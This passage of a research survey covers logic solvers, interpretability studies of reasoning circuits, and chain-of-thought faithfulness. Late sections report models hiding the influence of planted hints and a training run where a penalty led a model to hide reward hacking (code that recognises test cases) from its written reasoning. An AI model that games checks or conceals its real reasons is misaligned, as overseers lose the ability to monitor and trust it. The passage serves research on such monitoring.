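No certified set of formulas led to a wrong answer, but three quarters of the ProofWriter problems get no answer because a single uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. Clark and Katz also had to set up separate conversion rules for each benchmark, with a language model's help, and test them on cases from that benchmark. The sentences in these benchmarks are short and regular, and contract clauses would be much harder to cover.

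Even with more rules, certification would establish only that the formula matches *some* grammatical reading, which may not be the one the writer meant. For sentences like "Some birds do not fly", the program certified formulas that mean no bird flies. The grammar allows this reading, but speakers rarely intend it.

Telling a language model what was wrong with a rejected formula helped only modestly. Of 500 rejected translations, the model repaired 4.8% when only told to try again and 22.8% when given a short diagnosis. The rate rose to 62.6% when it also saw the formulas for the closest readings, but the task then required little more than copying one of them.

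### Who can check the translation

When a solver produces the proof, a program can check every step, so the reader only has to compare each sentence with its formula. Proofs in ordinary English cannot be checked automatically in this way. FOLIO problems average about five premises and ProofWriter problems about 19, so the comparison is manageable even when the proof is long. If the reader finds an error, it is in a particular formula, and they can correct that formula and run the solver again to see what changes.

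But the translation is still implicit reasoning. The language model decides which words become predicates, whether two phrases mean the same thing and which assumptions to include, and the formulas don't show why it made those choices. DeepSeek-R1's treatment of the Tokyo premise shows how much of the reasoning can happen during translation. If the model has already made the premise identical to the conclusion, the solver's proof only confirms that they are identical.

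Comparing sentences with formulas also takes skill. The list of error types that Kim and colleagues used draws on an earlier analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by logic students. Trained writers make mistakes too, as the audit of FOLIO's own formulas found. Some errors are visible only when several formulas are compared. Suppose a model translates the typing passage with a predicate NoSkills(x) but uses Skills(x) for option B. Each formula looks fine by itself, but B no longer follows because no formula states that the two predicates are opposites.

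Language models, at least small ones, are not yet a dependable substitute. Clark and Katz tested three models of up to about 7 billion parameters on long sentences, each paired with either a correct formula or one with a single error. The best model accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. Another method has a model translate the formula into English and back, then checks whether the result is equivalent to the starting formula. On ProofWriter sentences, this caught only 22% of the altered formulas. The test doesn't use the original sentence, so a wrong formula passes if the model translates it accurately both ways.

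Readers who don't know logic could look at an English version of the formulas instead. Fixed templates would probably be safer than a language model for producing it, since the model in *Logic-of-Thought* silently corrected a faulty formula while translating it back into English. A template's output, such as "For every x, if x cannot write essays, then x cannot use a computer", is clumsy, but it matches what the solver used.

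This approach applies only to questions about what follows from a text, which are rare in ReClor. To formalise the question about headlights, the language model would have to supply the idea that only careful drivers choose to keep their lights on. That idea is the answer, so the model would have answered the question before the solver ran.

### When a sentence has several meanings

"Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book or other:

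$$\exists y\,(\text{Book}(y) \wedge \forall x\,(\text{Student}(x) \rightarrow \text{Read}(x,y)))$$
$$\forall x\,(\text{Student}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Book}(y) \wedge \text{Read}(x,y)))$$

Clark and Katz cite an audit of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate formalisation. A system that outputs a single formula for such a sentence chooses one formalisation without telling the reader there were others. LINC has the same drawback because it takes a vote among ten translations and shows only the most common result.

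A better approach is to run the solver on each reading. If the question is whether every student read something, both readings give "true" and the ambiguity doesn't matter. Suppose instead that any book read by all the students will be on the exam, and the question is whether some book will be on it. The first reading gives "true" and the second "uncertain". When the answers differ like this, the system should show both readings and let a person who knows the context choose.

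Wang and colleagues propose something similar for contracts. When Z3 returns "neutral", it could also find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For the clause about using information only for the purpose of disclosure, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement defines that purpose. They haven't tested this with lawyers. It would also work only if the rest of the translation were right, because a wrong formula would lead Z3 to the wrong assumption.

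## What can be read from a language model's internal computation

A solver can take over the deduction, but a language model still does the translation. In the graph systems, a language model also does much of the scoring. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all the internal numbers it computes during this work, or change some and see whether the answer changes. Interpreting these numbers is hard because there are so many of them. Even a fairly small language model computes millions of attention weights for an input of 100 tokens.

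Researchers use two main methods to study a language model's internal computation. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property, such as which premise matters, from the language model's internal states. In a *causal intervention*, researchers change an internal state and measure the effect on the output.

### A proof tree in the attention weights

In an early probing study, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's attention weights contain the whole *reasoning tree* for a question, meaning the statements that the answer depends on and the order in which they combine. If the question is whether Charlie is kind, the fact "Charlie is blue" is at the bottom of the tree (height 0) and the rule "If someone is blue then they are kind" is above it (height 1). The other statements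 in the problem are not in the tree.

Each layer of a language model has several *attention heads*, which each compute their own weights. The researchers averaged over the heads and kept only the attention from the question to each statement, which leaves one number per statement and layer. Their probe, MechanisticProbe, then works in two stages:

$$P(G \mid A) = P(V \mid A)\cdot P(G \mid V, A)$$

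$A$ stands for the simplified attention weights, $V$ for the set of needed statements and $G$ for the tree. The probe first classifies each statement as needed or not, then assigns each needed statement a height. Both times, it compares the statement's numbers with the most similar labelled examples. Hou and colleagues chose this simple method so that the probe couldn't learn to solve the problems itself.

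If $F$ is the probe's F1 score on a trained model and $F_0$ its score on a model with random weights, the published score is

$$S = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

A score of 0 means training added nothing the probe can detect, and 1 means the probe makes no errors. The table gives scores, multiplied by 100, for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on ProofWriter problems that need one inference. One set of scores is for the model with four worked examples in its prompt, and the other is for the model after extra training on the task.

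| Statements in the problem | Worked examples: accuracy (%) | Worked examples: needed statements | Worked examples: heights | Extra training: needed statements | Extra training: heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 | 48.1 | 96.2 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 77.6 | 32.7 | 93.5 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 94.4 |

The probe assigns heights well but identifies the needed statements poorly when there are many others. LLaMA with extra training reached 100% accuracy, even though the probe scored only 17 on needed statements in the longest problems. The averaged attention weights must therefore miss much of what the model does to get its answers.

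In one-step problems, the probe may also score well on heights merely because the model attends differently to sentences with "if", since the lower statement is a fact and the upper one is a rule. A tree in the attention weights doesn't guarantee a right answer. On school science questions, the probe found the needed statements almost perfectly (97), but LLaMA answered only about 56% of those questions correctly.

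Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on the lower layers alone. The score for needed statements stopped rising by the second layer, while the score for heights kept rising until the middle layers. This would fit a model that first picks out the relevant statements and then combines them.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use to produce its answer. For example, a network that processes a whole passage will probably encode the number of commas in it. A probe could detect that number, but this wouldn't show that the network reasons by counting commas. Similarly, a probe could detect a reasoning tree that the network doesn't use to produce its answer.

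Hou and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tested for it by removing attention heads from GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that they had trained to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most sharply on numbers of a particular rank lowered accuracy a lot. Removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions in the list made little difference. So GPT-2 uses the rank information, but any method of finding the $k$-th smallest number would need it. Hou and colleagues did not repeat the test for LLaMA and ProofWriter.

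*Activation patching* is a more precise causal intervention. To apply it to the typing question, a researcher writes a second version that reverses the second conditional, which changes the right answer from B to C. The researcher runs a model on both versions and saves its internal states, then runs it on the altered version again, but replaces the state at one layer and one token with the state from the original version. If the model switches from C back to B, the substituted state contained information about the direction of the conditional, and the model used it. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the information travels.

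Patching tests whether a model uses the information it carries. But if several heads carry the same information, disrupting one of them may not change the output. Knowing where information travels also doesn't show what the network computes from it.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the most complete accounts of multi-step reasoning inside a network. The network is tiny, with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, and was trained to find paths in trees. Its input lists the links of a 16-node tree, then names a goal and the root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

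Maltoni and Ferrara, in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, use the same task and give an example that is easy to follow. The root is 4 and the goal is 9. The links include 4→8, 4→13, 8→2, 8→11, 2→5 and 5→9. At the root, the network has to choose between 8 and 13, and neither link on its own shows which of them leads to 9. Working backwards is easier because every node has only one parent. According to Brinkmann and colleagues' account, the six-layer network would proceed like this:

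| Layer | What the attention head writes at the final position | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | copies the goal |
| 2 | 5 | finds the link that ends in 9 |
| 3 | 2 | finds the link that ends in 5 |
| 4 | 8 | finds the link that ends in 2 |
| 5 | 4 | finds the link that ends in 8, and reaches the root |

The network then outputs 8, the node just below the root on this path. All of this happens before it produces its first token. Computer scientists call this procedure *backward chaining*, and many automated reasoning programs use it.

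To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two links above the goal, its output on any other tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. The substitutions preserved close to 100% of the network's performance on paths of up to five links. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching provides, because it tests what a state represents as well as whether the state matters.

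With six layers, the network can climb at most five links. On longer paths it also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the partial paths at positions it no longer uses, such as commas. Replacing the states at those positions had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect on paths of five and a substantial effect on longer ones. The network also has a fallback that raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are dead ends. These mechanisms don't fully explain its behaviour on long paths, where the heads in the last two layers no longer fit the simple account.

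Someone who knows this mechanism can predict that mistakes are more likely on paths longer than five links. But the researchers built the task to be easy to analyse. It has no natural language, the network has separate tokens for the start and end of a link, and the analysis covers only inputs that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards. Large language models may solve such problems differently.

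### Truth values in larger models

Newer studies examine models that learned from ordinary text. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where the correct continuation is "True". Changing B to True makes it "False". The problems cover 11 kinds of logical rule. "One-hop" problems can be solved directly from the stated facts, while "two-hop" problems require working out the value of an intermediate variable first.

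The researchers measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the opposite answer, and how far an intervention moved this difference. They describe four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Staged computation | They replaced the states for the facts, the formula or the final query with an average, at each layer | The facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the query in late layers |
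| Information transmission | They patched the state at individual tokens | Nearly all of the effect came from tokens that end a segment, such as "False" in "B is False" |
| Fact retrospection | They patched the truth values in later layers | The truth values still affected the answer, especially in two-hop problems |
| Specialised heads | They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with averages | In the two Qwen3 models, accuracy fell much further than with randomly chosen heads |

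The stages kept their order when the researchers put the formula before the facts, so they don't simply follow the order of the text. Truth values also had more influence in late layers when problems were harder for the models, with an average correlation of 0.45.

The evidence for all four mechanisms is strongest in Qwen3. Removing almost any heads damaged Mistral, and in Llama the different kinds of head did not separate cleanly. In one part of fact retrospection, influence shifts from truth values to variables in the middle layers. The paper describes this shift as universal across the models, but it was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

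Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which a model answered both the original and the altered problem correctly. When the facts came first, that was about 76% of pairs for the Qwen3 models, 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Guessing by coin toss would get both answers right 25% of the time. If Llama solved some pairs and guessed on the rest, it would have solved about 18% of all pairs and guessed both answers correctly on another 20%. Much of the Llama and Mistral analysis may therefore cover answers that involved no reasoning.

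The study's largest gap is in explaining the logical step. Besides attention, each layer has a component called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's state separately. The study shows when the MLPs matter but not what they compute, so it can't explain how a model gets from "B is False" to "¬B is true", which is the most important step for someone who suspects that a model has overlooked a "not".

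### How a model chooses the next step of a derivation

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, its internal computation determines each step. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the attention heads that select these steps. They had models write derivations in a compact notation, for instance that A together with Rule 4 gives D. The models were least certain at tokens that select a premise, determine whether to stop adding premises, or select a rule.

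For each decision, the researchers made pairs of problems with different right choices. To study rule selection, for example, they moved the content of Rule 4 to a rule that the derivation had not used, and gave Rule 4 a condition that nothing satisfies. They then patched states from the original problem into the altered one. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the original choice minus its score for the altered choice. The share of the original behaviour that a patch restores is

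$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 on the original problem, −2 on the altered one and 3.4 after patching, the patch restores 5.4 of the 6 points lost, or 90%.

Patching about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the difference for premise and rule selection, and roughly 60–85% for the decision to stop adding premises. In Llama, patching a single head restored more than 30% of the difference for rule selection. The heads that read facts and rules from the problem were harder to isolate. Patching them usually had a much smaller effect, probably because other heads carry the same information.

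The researchers also switched off the heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total. The models then got almost no steps right on the artificial problems. On two existing benchmarks, the accuracy of one model, phi-4, fell to 35% (ProntoQA) and 41% (ProofWriter), close to chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect.

The damaged models still wrote derivations in the correct format, with premises, rules and conclusions in their usual places, so a reader who checked only the format would not have noticed anything wrong.

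Switching off these heads also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test, though by less, so they aren't used only for logic. Nguyen and colleagues point out that setting a head's output to zero can put a network into a state it never encounters in normal use, which may account for some of the damage. They did not study the MLPs. The heads that control the order in which a model explores the facts had weaker and less consistent effects, so the study explains single steps better than the overall plan.

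### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic traced a two-step inference in which its Claude model combined facts it had learned in training. Claude had to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the word "Austin". The sentence doesn't mention Texas. Claude could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

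The researchers represented Claude's internal states as *features*, patterns of activity that tend to occur with a particular concept. They then graphed how the features influenced one another, leaving out the less important features to make the graph readable. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. In the most informative test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento" although Dallas was still in the sentence, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain.

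*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the graph method captures only a fraction of what Claude does, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added a way to explain why attention moves information from one word to another. This is important for studying logic because a model has to find the right premise before it can use it.

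Researchers find features by training a separate network to re-express the model's states, and that network may introduce artefacts. They used one because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, a common choice for the separate network. This suggests that the separate network is less necessary than people thought. Tracing circuits through neurons would avoid any artefacts it introduces, but a person would still have to work out how the neurons interact.

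### Shortcuts that look like reasoning

A model can also give right answers without reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). The model had to decide whether a statement about Alice follows from facts about her and rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The researchers first proved that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand so that it applies the rules layer by layer. This version solved every problem that needed at most ten steps.

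They then trained an ordinary BERT on two sets of random problems. For one set, a program chose facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. For the other, it first decided which statements should be true and then chose facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce every possible problem, only with different frequencies. Accuracy in percent, where guessing gives about 50:

| Training set | Test set | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
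|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

A network that had learned the rules of logic would do equally well on both. Training on a mixture didn't fix this. Accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers changed the second method slightly.

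One shortcut is to guess the answer from the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". Zhang and colleagues argue that countless patterns like this follow from logic itself, so even careful dataset construction can't remove them all.

*Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) reports a similar failure for RoBERTa-large. The researchers trained the model on one logic dataset, froze it, and trained a small probe on its final layer to answer questions from another. When the model had been trained on RuleTaker, the probe got 99.4% on RuleTaker but only 36.0% on LogicNLI. Guessing on LogicNLI gives 25%, and a model trained on LogicNLI gets 68.0%. When the model had been trained on Zhang and colleagues' problems, the probe got 51.0% on RuleTaker, about the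 same as guessing.

This evidence is less direct. Training on one dataset can remove information from the final layer that another dataset needs, even if earlier layers still contain it. The paper also found that accuracy rose mostly in the last layers and interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned features of each dataset, but a network that reasoned step by step would also reach its answer in the last layers.

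In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) show that the same kind of network can learn either a stepwise method or a shortcut. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions with at most five steps. When each line came after the lines it depended on, the network solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Patching showed that intermediate results passed from one step to the next in successive layers.

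When the researchers shuffled the lines, the network learned to combine the numbers directly without working out the variables. For example, if $a = 2 + 3$, $b = a + 4$ and $c = b - 1$, combining the numbers with their signs gives 2 + 3 + 4 − 1 = 8, which is the correct value of $c$ whatever the order of the lines. But if $b = 9 - a$ instead, the shortcut gives 2 + 3 + 9 − 1 = 13, while the right answer is 3. Large language models also did badly on problems of this kind when they had to answer without writing out steps.

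Maltoni and Ferrara note that studies of large pretrained models often can't rule out shortcuts, because a sophisticated shortcut may produce the same tidy patterns as real deduction. This applies to the truth-value study too, since its models could have a layered process that works only on short formulas.

One good reply is that shortcuts are not inevitable, at least in small networks. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained networks on the same family of problems as Zhang and colleagues, but added pairs of near-identical problems with opposite answers. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They also trained each network to answer directly and to write out the steps, without letting the direct answer draw on the written steps. This raised the accuracy of direct answers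 on the second type of problem by about 19 points on average.

With enough layers, direct answers became nearly as accurate as answers given after written steps, even on larger problems. Direct answers remained less accurate on proofs longer than those in training. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that their networks may still exploit subtler patterns.

The other reply is that inspection succeeds when it finds a shortcut. The network uses the shortcut to get its answers, so a description of it is faithful, and people can use it to decide which answers to doubt. For example, Lin and colleagues' analysis predicts errors whenever a line subtracts a variable. Someone who knew this could check those problems, which an accuracy score alone would not identify.

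### Exam passages

None of these experiments used passages like ReClor's, and extending them to such passages would be difficult. MechanisticProbe needs the correct reasoning tree for each training example, but ReClor provides only the letter of the right answer. Many of its questions, such as the one about headlights, have no obvious tree.

Patching requires two versions of a passage that differ in one small way and have different right answers. Reversing a conditional in the typing question produces such a pair. It's less clear what to change in a question about the flaw in an argument, because a small edit can weaken the argument without making another option correct.

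In artificial problems, a variable called B looks the same wherever it occurs, but in an exam passage a model may have to connect "gets married" with "his wedding" before it can apply any rule. Nobody yet knows whether the heads that select premises and rules in short symbolic problems do the same job in exam passages, or if these passages involve different parts of the network.

Long texts are also hard to trace. The typing passage has about 40 words and its answer options have about 80, so tracing even this one question with Anthropic's 2025 method could take many hours. Current models often write thousands of words before they answer, and a full trace would have to cover the computation behind all of them.

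The studies of logic in pretrained models also average their results over many prompts. An average can show that a certain attention head usually retrieves the relevant fact, but not whether it did so for a particular answer. Someone checking a doubtful answer would have to rerun the interventions on the passage in question. They would need a suitably altered version of that passage and some idea of which error to look for.

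## Reasoning steps that the model writes out in words

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. For the typing question, such a *chain of thought* might be:

1. Anyone who writes essays with a word processor can use a computer.
2. Anyone who can use a computer has some keyboarding skills.
3. So anyone who writes the essays has some keyboarding skills, which is option B.

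A chain of thought is explicit reasoning because the model writes its steps as text. But the same network also writes the answer, with the whole passage still in its input. In Selection-Inference, the component that draws a conclusion sees only the chosen premises, and in Logic-LM, a solver derives the result from the formulas. A chain of thought has no such restriction, so the model could give an answer that doesn't follow from its steps, or it could have selected an answer while processing the question and then written steps to fit.

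Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that AI developers monitor chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, since developers' decisions can make the written reasoning less informative.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a chain of thought by planting a hint in the question. Suppose a model answers B to the typing question. A researcher asks again and adds that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the remark probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain should mention the remark. A chain that argues for D only from the sentences about keyboards and computers leaves out the real reason.

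In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, from 7 to 685 billion parameters. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young used six kinds of hint, such as someone's opinion, a visual pattern or a clue in the metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young measured how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledged the hint's influence.

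The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to someone's opinion (53.9%). An earlier study with the same kinds of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

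All these rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints about someone's opinion, some classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer text. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answer texts. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the answer text is a summary that omits most of the working. Keywords may also match a passage that mentions the hint but dismisses it. Under any of these explanations, a user who reads only the answer text will miss most of the acknowledgements.

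Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a helpful hint leads to the right answer, the reader sees a sound derivation and has no reason to suspect that the model might fail without the hint.

Hint tests cover only the influences that researchers plant. In ReClor, right answers are slightly more likely to be longer, and a model that had learned this pattern could acknowledge every planted hint without ever mentioning length.

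### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can make a model leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case of this at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. A shortcut here is a solution that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

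Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the training run as small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts appeared 26% more often in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

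In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the other run. Someone monitoring only the wording would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

Cheng (2026), who quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than all current models on CoTControl. This benchmark measures how well models can control their own chains of thought. It did not exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so nobody knew this at the time.

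### Removing and corrupting steps

A model can mention every influence on its answer and still not use the steps it writes. Researchers test whether the steps matter by editing them. They might cut the typing chain off after step 1 and ask for the answer immediately, or change step 2 to "Some people who can use a computer have no keyboarding skills", so that B no longer follows. If the model still answers B, it probably did not need the original step. Young summarises an early study of Claude models in which researchers truncated, corrupted and reworded chains, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

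Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a version of this test to 16 models. They removed one sentence of the chain at a time and called the share of removals that changed the answer *necessity*. They also gave the model each sentence alone and called the share that recovered the original answer *sufficiency*. The table gives both, in percent, for judging whether film reviews are positive or negative and for school mathematics:

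| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three modes of written reasoning. In *genuine reasoning*, writing steps improves accuracy and the individual steps matter. In *scaffolding*, writing steps improves accuracy but no particular step matters. For example, Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the mathematics problems right without written steps and 96% with them, yet removing a step almost never changed its answer. In *decoration*, writing steps doesn't improve accuracy and the individual steps don't matter, as with GPT-5.4 on reviews.

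Low necessity may simply mean that the steps are redundant. If a review is bad for three reasons and the chain lists all three, removing one leaves two good reasons for the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty's own follow-up fits this explanation. Removing a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time on artificial reviews with a single cue, and 35% of the time on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. A strong model may also score low because it can work out the missing step again from the question.

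High necessity is also ambiguous. For the review "very, very slow", MiniMax-M2.5 changed its answer from "negative" to "positive" when the researchers removed its remark that "very, very" amplifies the sentiment. Its statement that "slow" is negative remained in another step. The researchers use this as an example of genuine reasoning, but a person who followed the remaining steps would still have answered "negative".

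The figures for o4-mini on reviews are hard to believe. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed from a single step would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Either it nearly always gave the opposite answer or, more plausibly, it often gave no usable answer and the scoring counted this as a change. Kimi-K2.5's score of 3% on reviews without written steps may have the same problem, though the model scored 0% with all three stricter prompts the researchers tried.

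Basu and Chakraborty conclude that only reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, makes steps matter. This fits poorly with Young's list of models, which gives reinforcement learning as the training method of GPT-OSS-120B. Basu and Chakraborty class GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, and its necessity on reviews was 0.3%.

Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 for better reasoning did little to help. When told to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average, up from 12.3, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

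### Changing the hidden states behind a step

Removing a step shows at most that the answer changed. A stricter test predicts what it should change to. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built problems that make such predictions possible. Each is a chain of two to six lookups among made-up names, so the model can't know the answers from its training. A simple case in the same style would be:

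- The guide of Mip is Dorn.
- The rival of Dorn is Fesk.
- The rival of Tavo is Wug.

When asked for the rival of Mip's guide, the model first writes "Dorn" and then answers "Fesk". In a second run, the researchers change the first fact so that Mip's guide is Tavo. They then take the hidden states at the written step "Tavo" and patch them into the first run in place of those at "Dorn", while the text still reads "Dorn". If the model uses what the step represents, its answer should change specifically to "Wug", Tavo's rival.

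The results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, were as follows:

| What the researchers changed | Answer switched to the predicted one (%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at the written step | 76.9 |
| Hidden states at a random position | 11.3 |
| Hidden states at the original fact in the question | 83 |
| The wording of the step itself | 88.2 |

Most of the written steps carried information that the answer depended on. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems. Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% throughout.

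Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that tests that edit the text overstate faithfulness. On matched items, 111 answers switched only after the text edit and 14 switched only after the change to the hidden states, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the two methods was largest on two-step problems, at 20 points.

But the second method may understate the figure. The researchers replaced the states at only the eighth of 36 layers, so the states in the layers below still represented "Dorn", and later words could draw on them. Even changing the original fact by this method worked only 83% of the time, less often than the text edit. The true figure may lie between the two. Unlike most exam questions, these problems also leave a model few ways to reach the answer except by following the chain.

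### Concepts that the direct answer and the chain share

LogiQA is among the datasets in Wang, Wang and colleagues' *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), along with one set of mathematics questions and two of science questions. The researchers ran five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters twice on each question, once answering directly and once after a written chain. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express hidden states as features, to find the features active at the answer position in both runs. Then they removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the drop in the probability of the answer:

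$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $\mathbf{r}$ the hidden state and $\mathbf{r}'$ the same state without the shared features. If the probability of B falls from 0.8 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.5.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of random ones, and the effect usually peaked in the middle to late layers. The overlap between the two runs was a weak predictor of the size of the effect. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. In a case study, some features that mattered to the answer did not correspond to anything in the written chain.

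The experiment does not support Wang and colleagues' reading of a large $\Delta p$ as evidence of a faithful chain, because they included only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. If both runs end in B, they may share features that simply represent "B", and removing those would lower the probability of B even if the model had ignored every step it wrote. The weak link between overlap and effect is the more useful result, because it is a reason not to judge a chain by how closely its concepts resemble the model's internal ones.

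### Reasoning that never becomes words

Written reasoning is slow because the model produces it one token at a time. *Latent reasoning* models avoid this. An ordinary model converts its last hidden vector into a word, which becomes the next input. A latent-reasoning model feeds the vector straight back:

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbf{h}_t \rightarrow \text{word} \rightarrow \mathbf{x}_{t+1} \qquad\qquad \text{latent: } \mathbf{h}_t \rightarrow \mathbf{x}_{t+1}$$

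Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the vector at step $t$ and $\mathbf{x}_{t+1}$ is the next input. After a fixed number of such steps, often six, the model gives its answer in words. Researchers have mostly studied two designs, Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps, and training replaces them one by one with vectors. CODI learns to match the hidden states of a version that writes out its steps.

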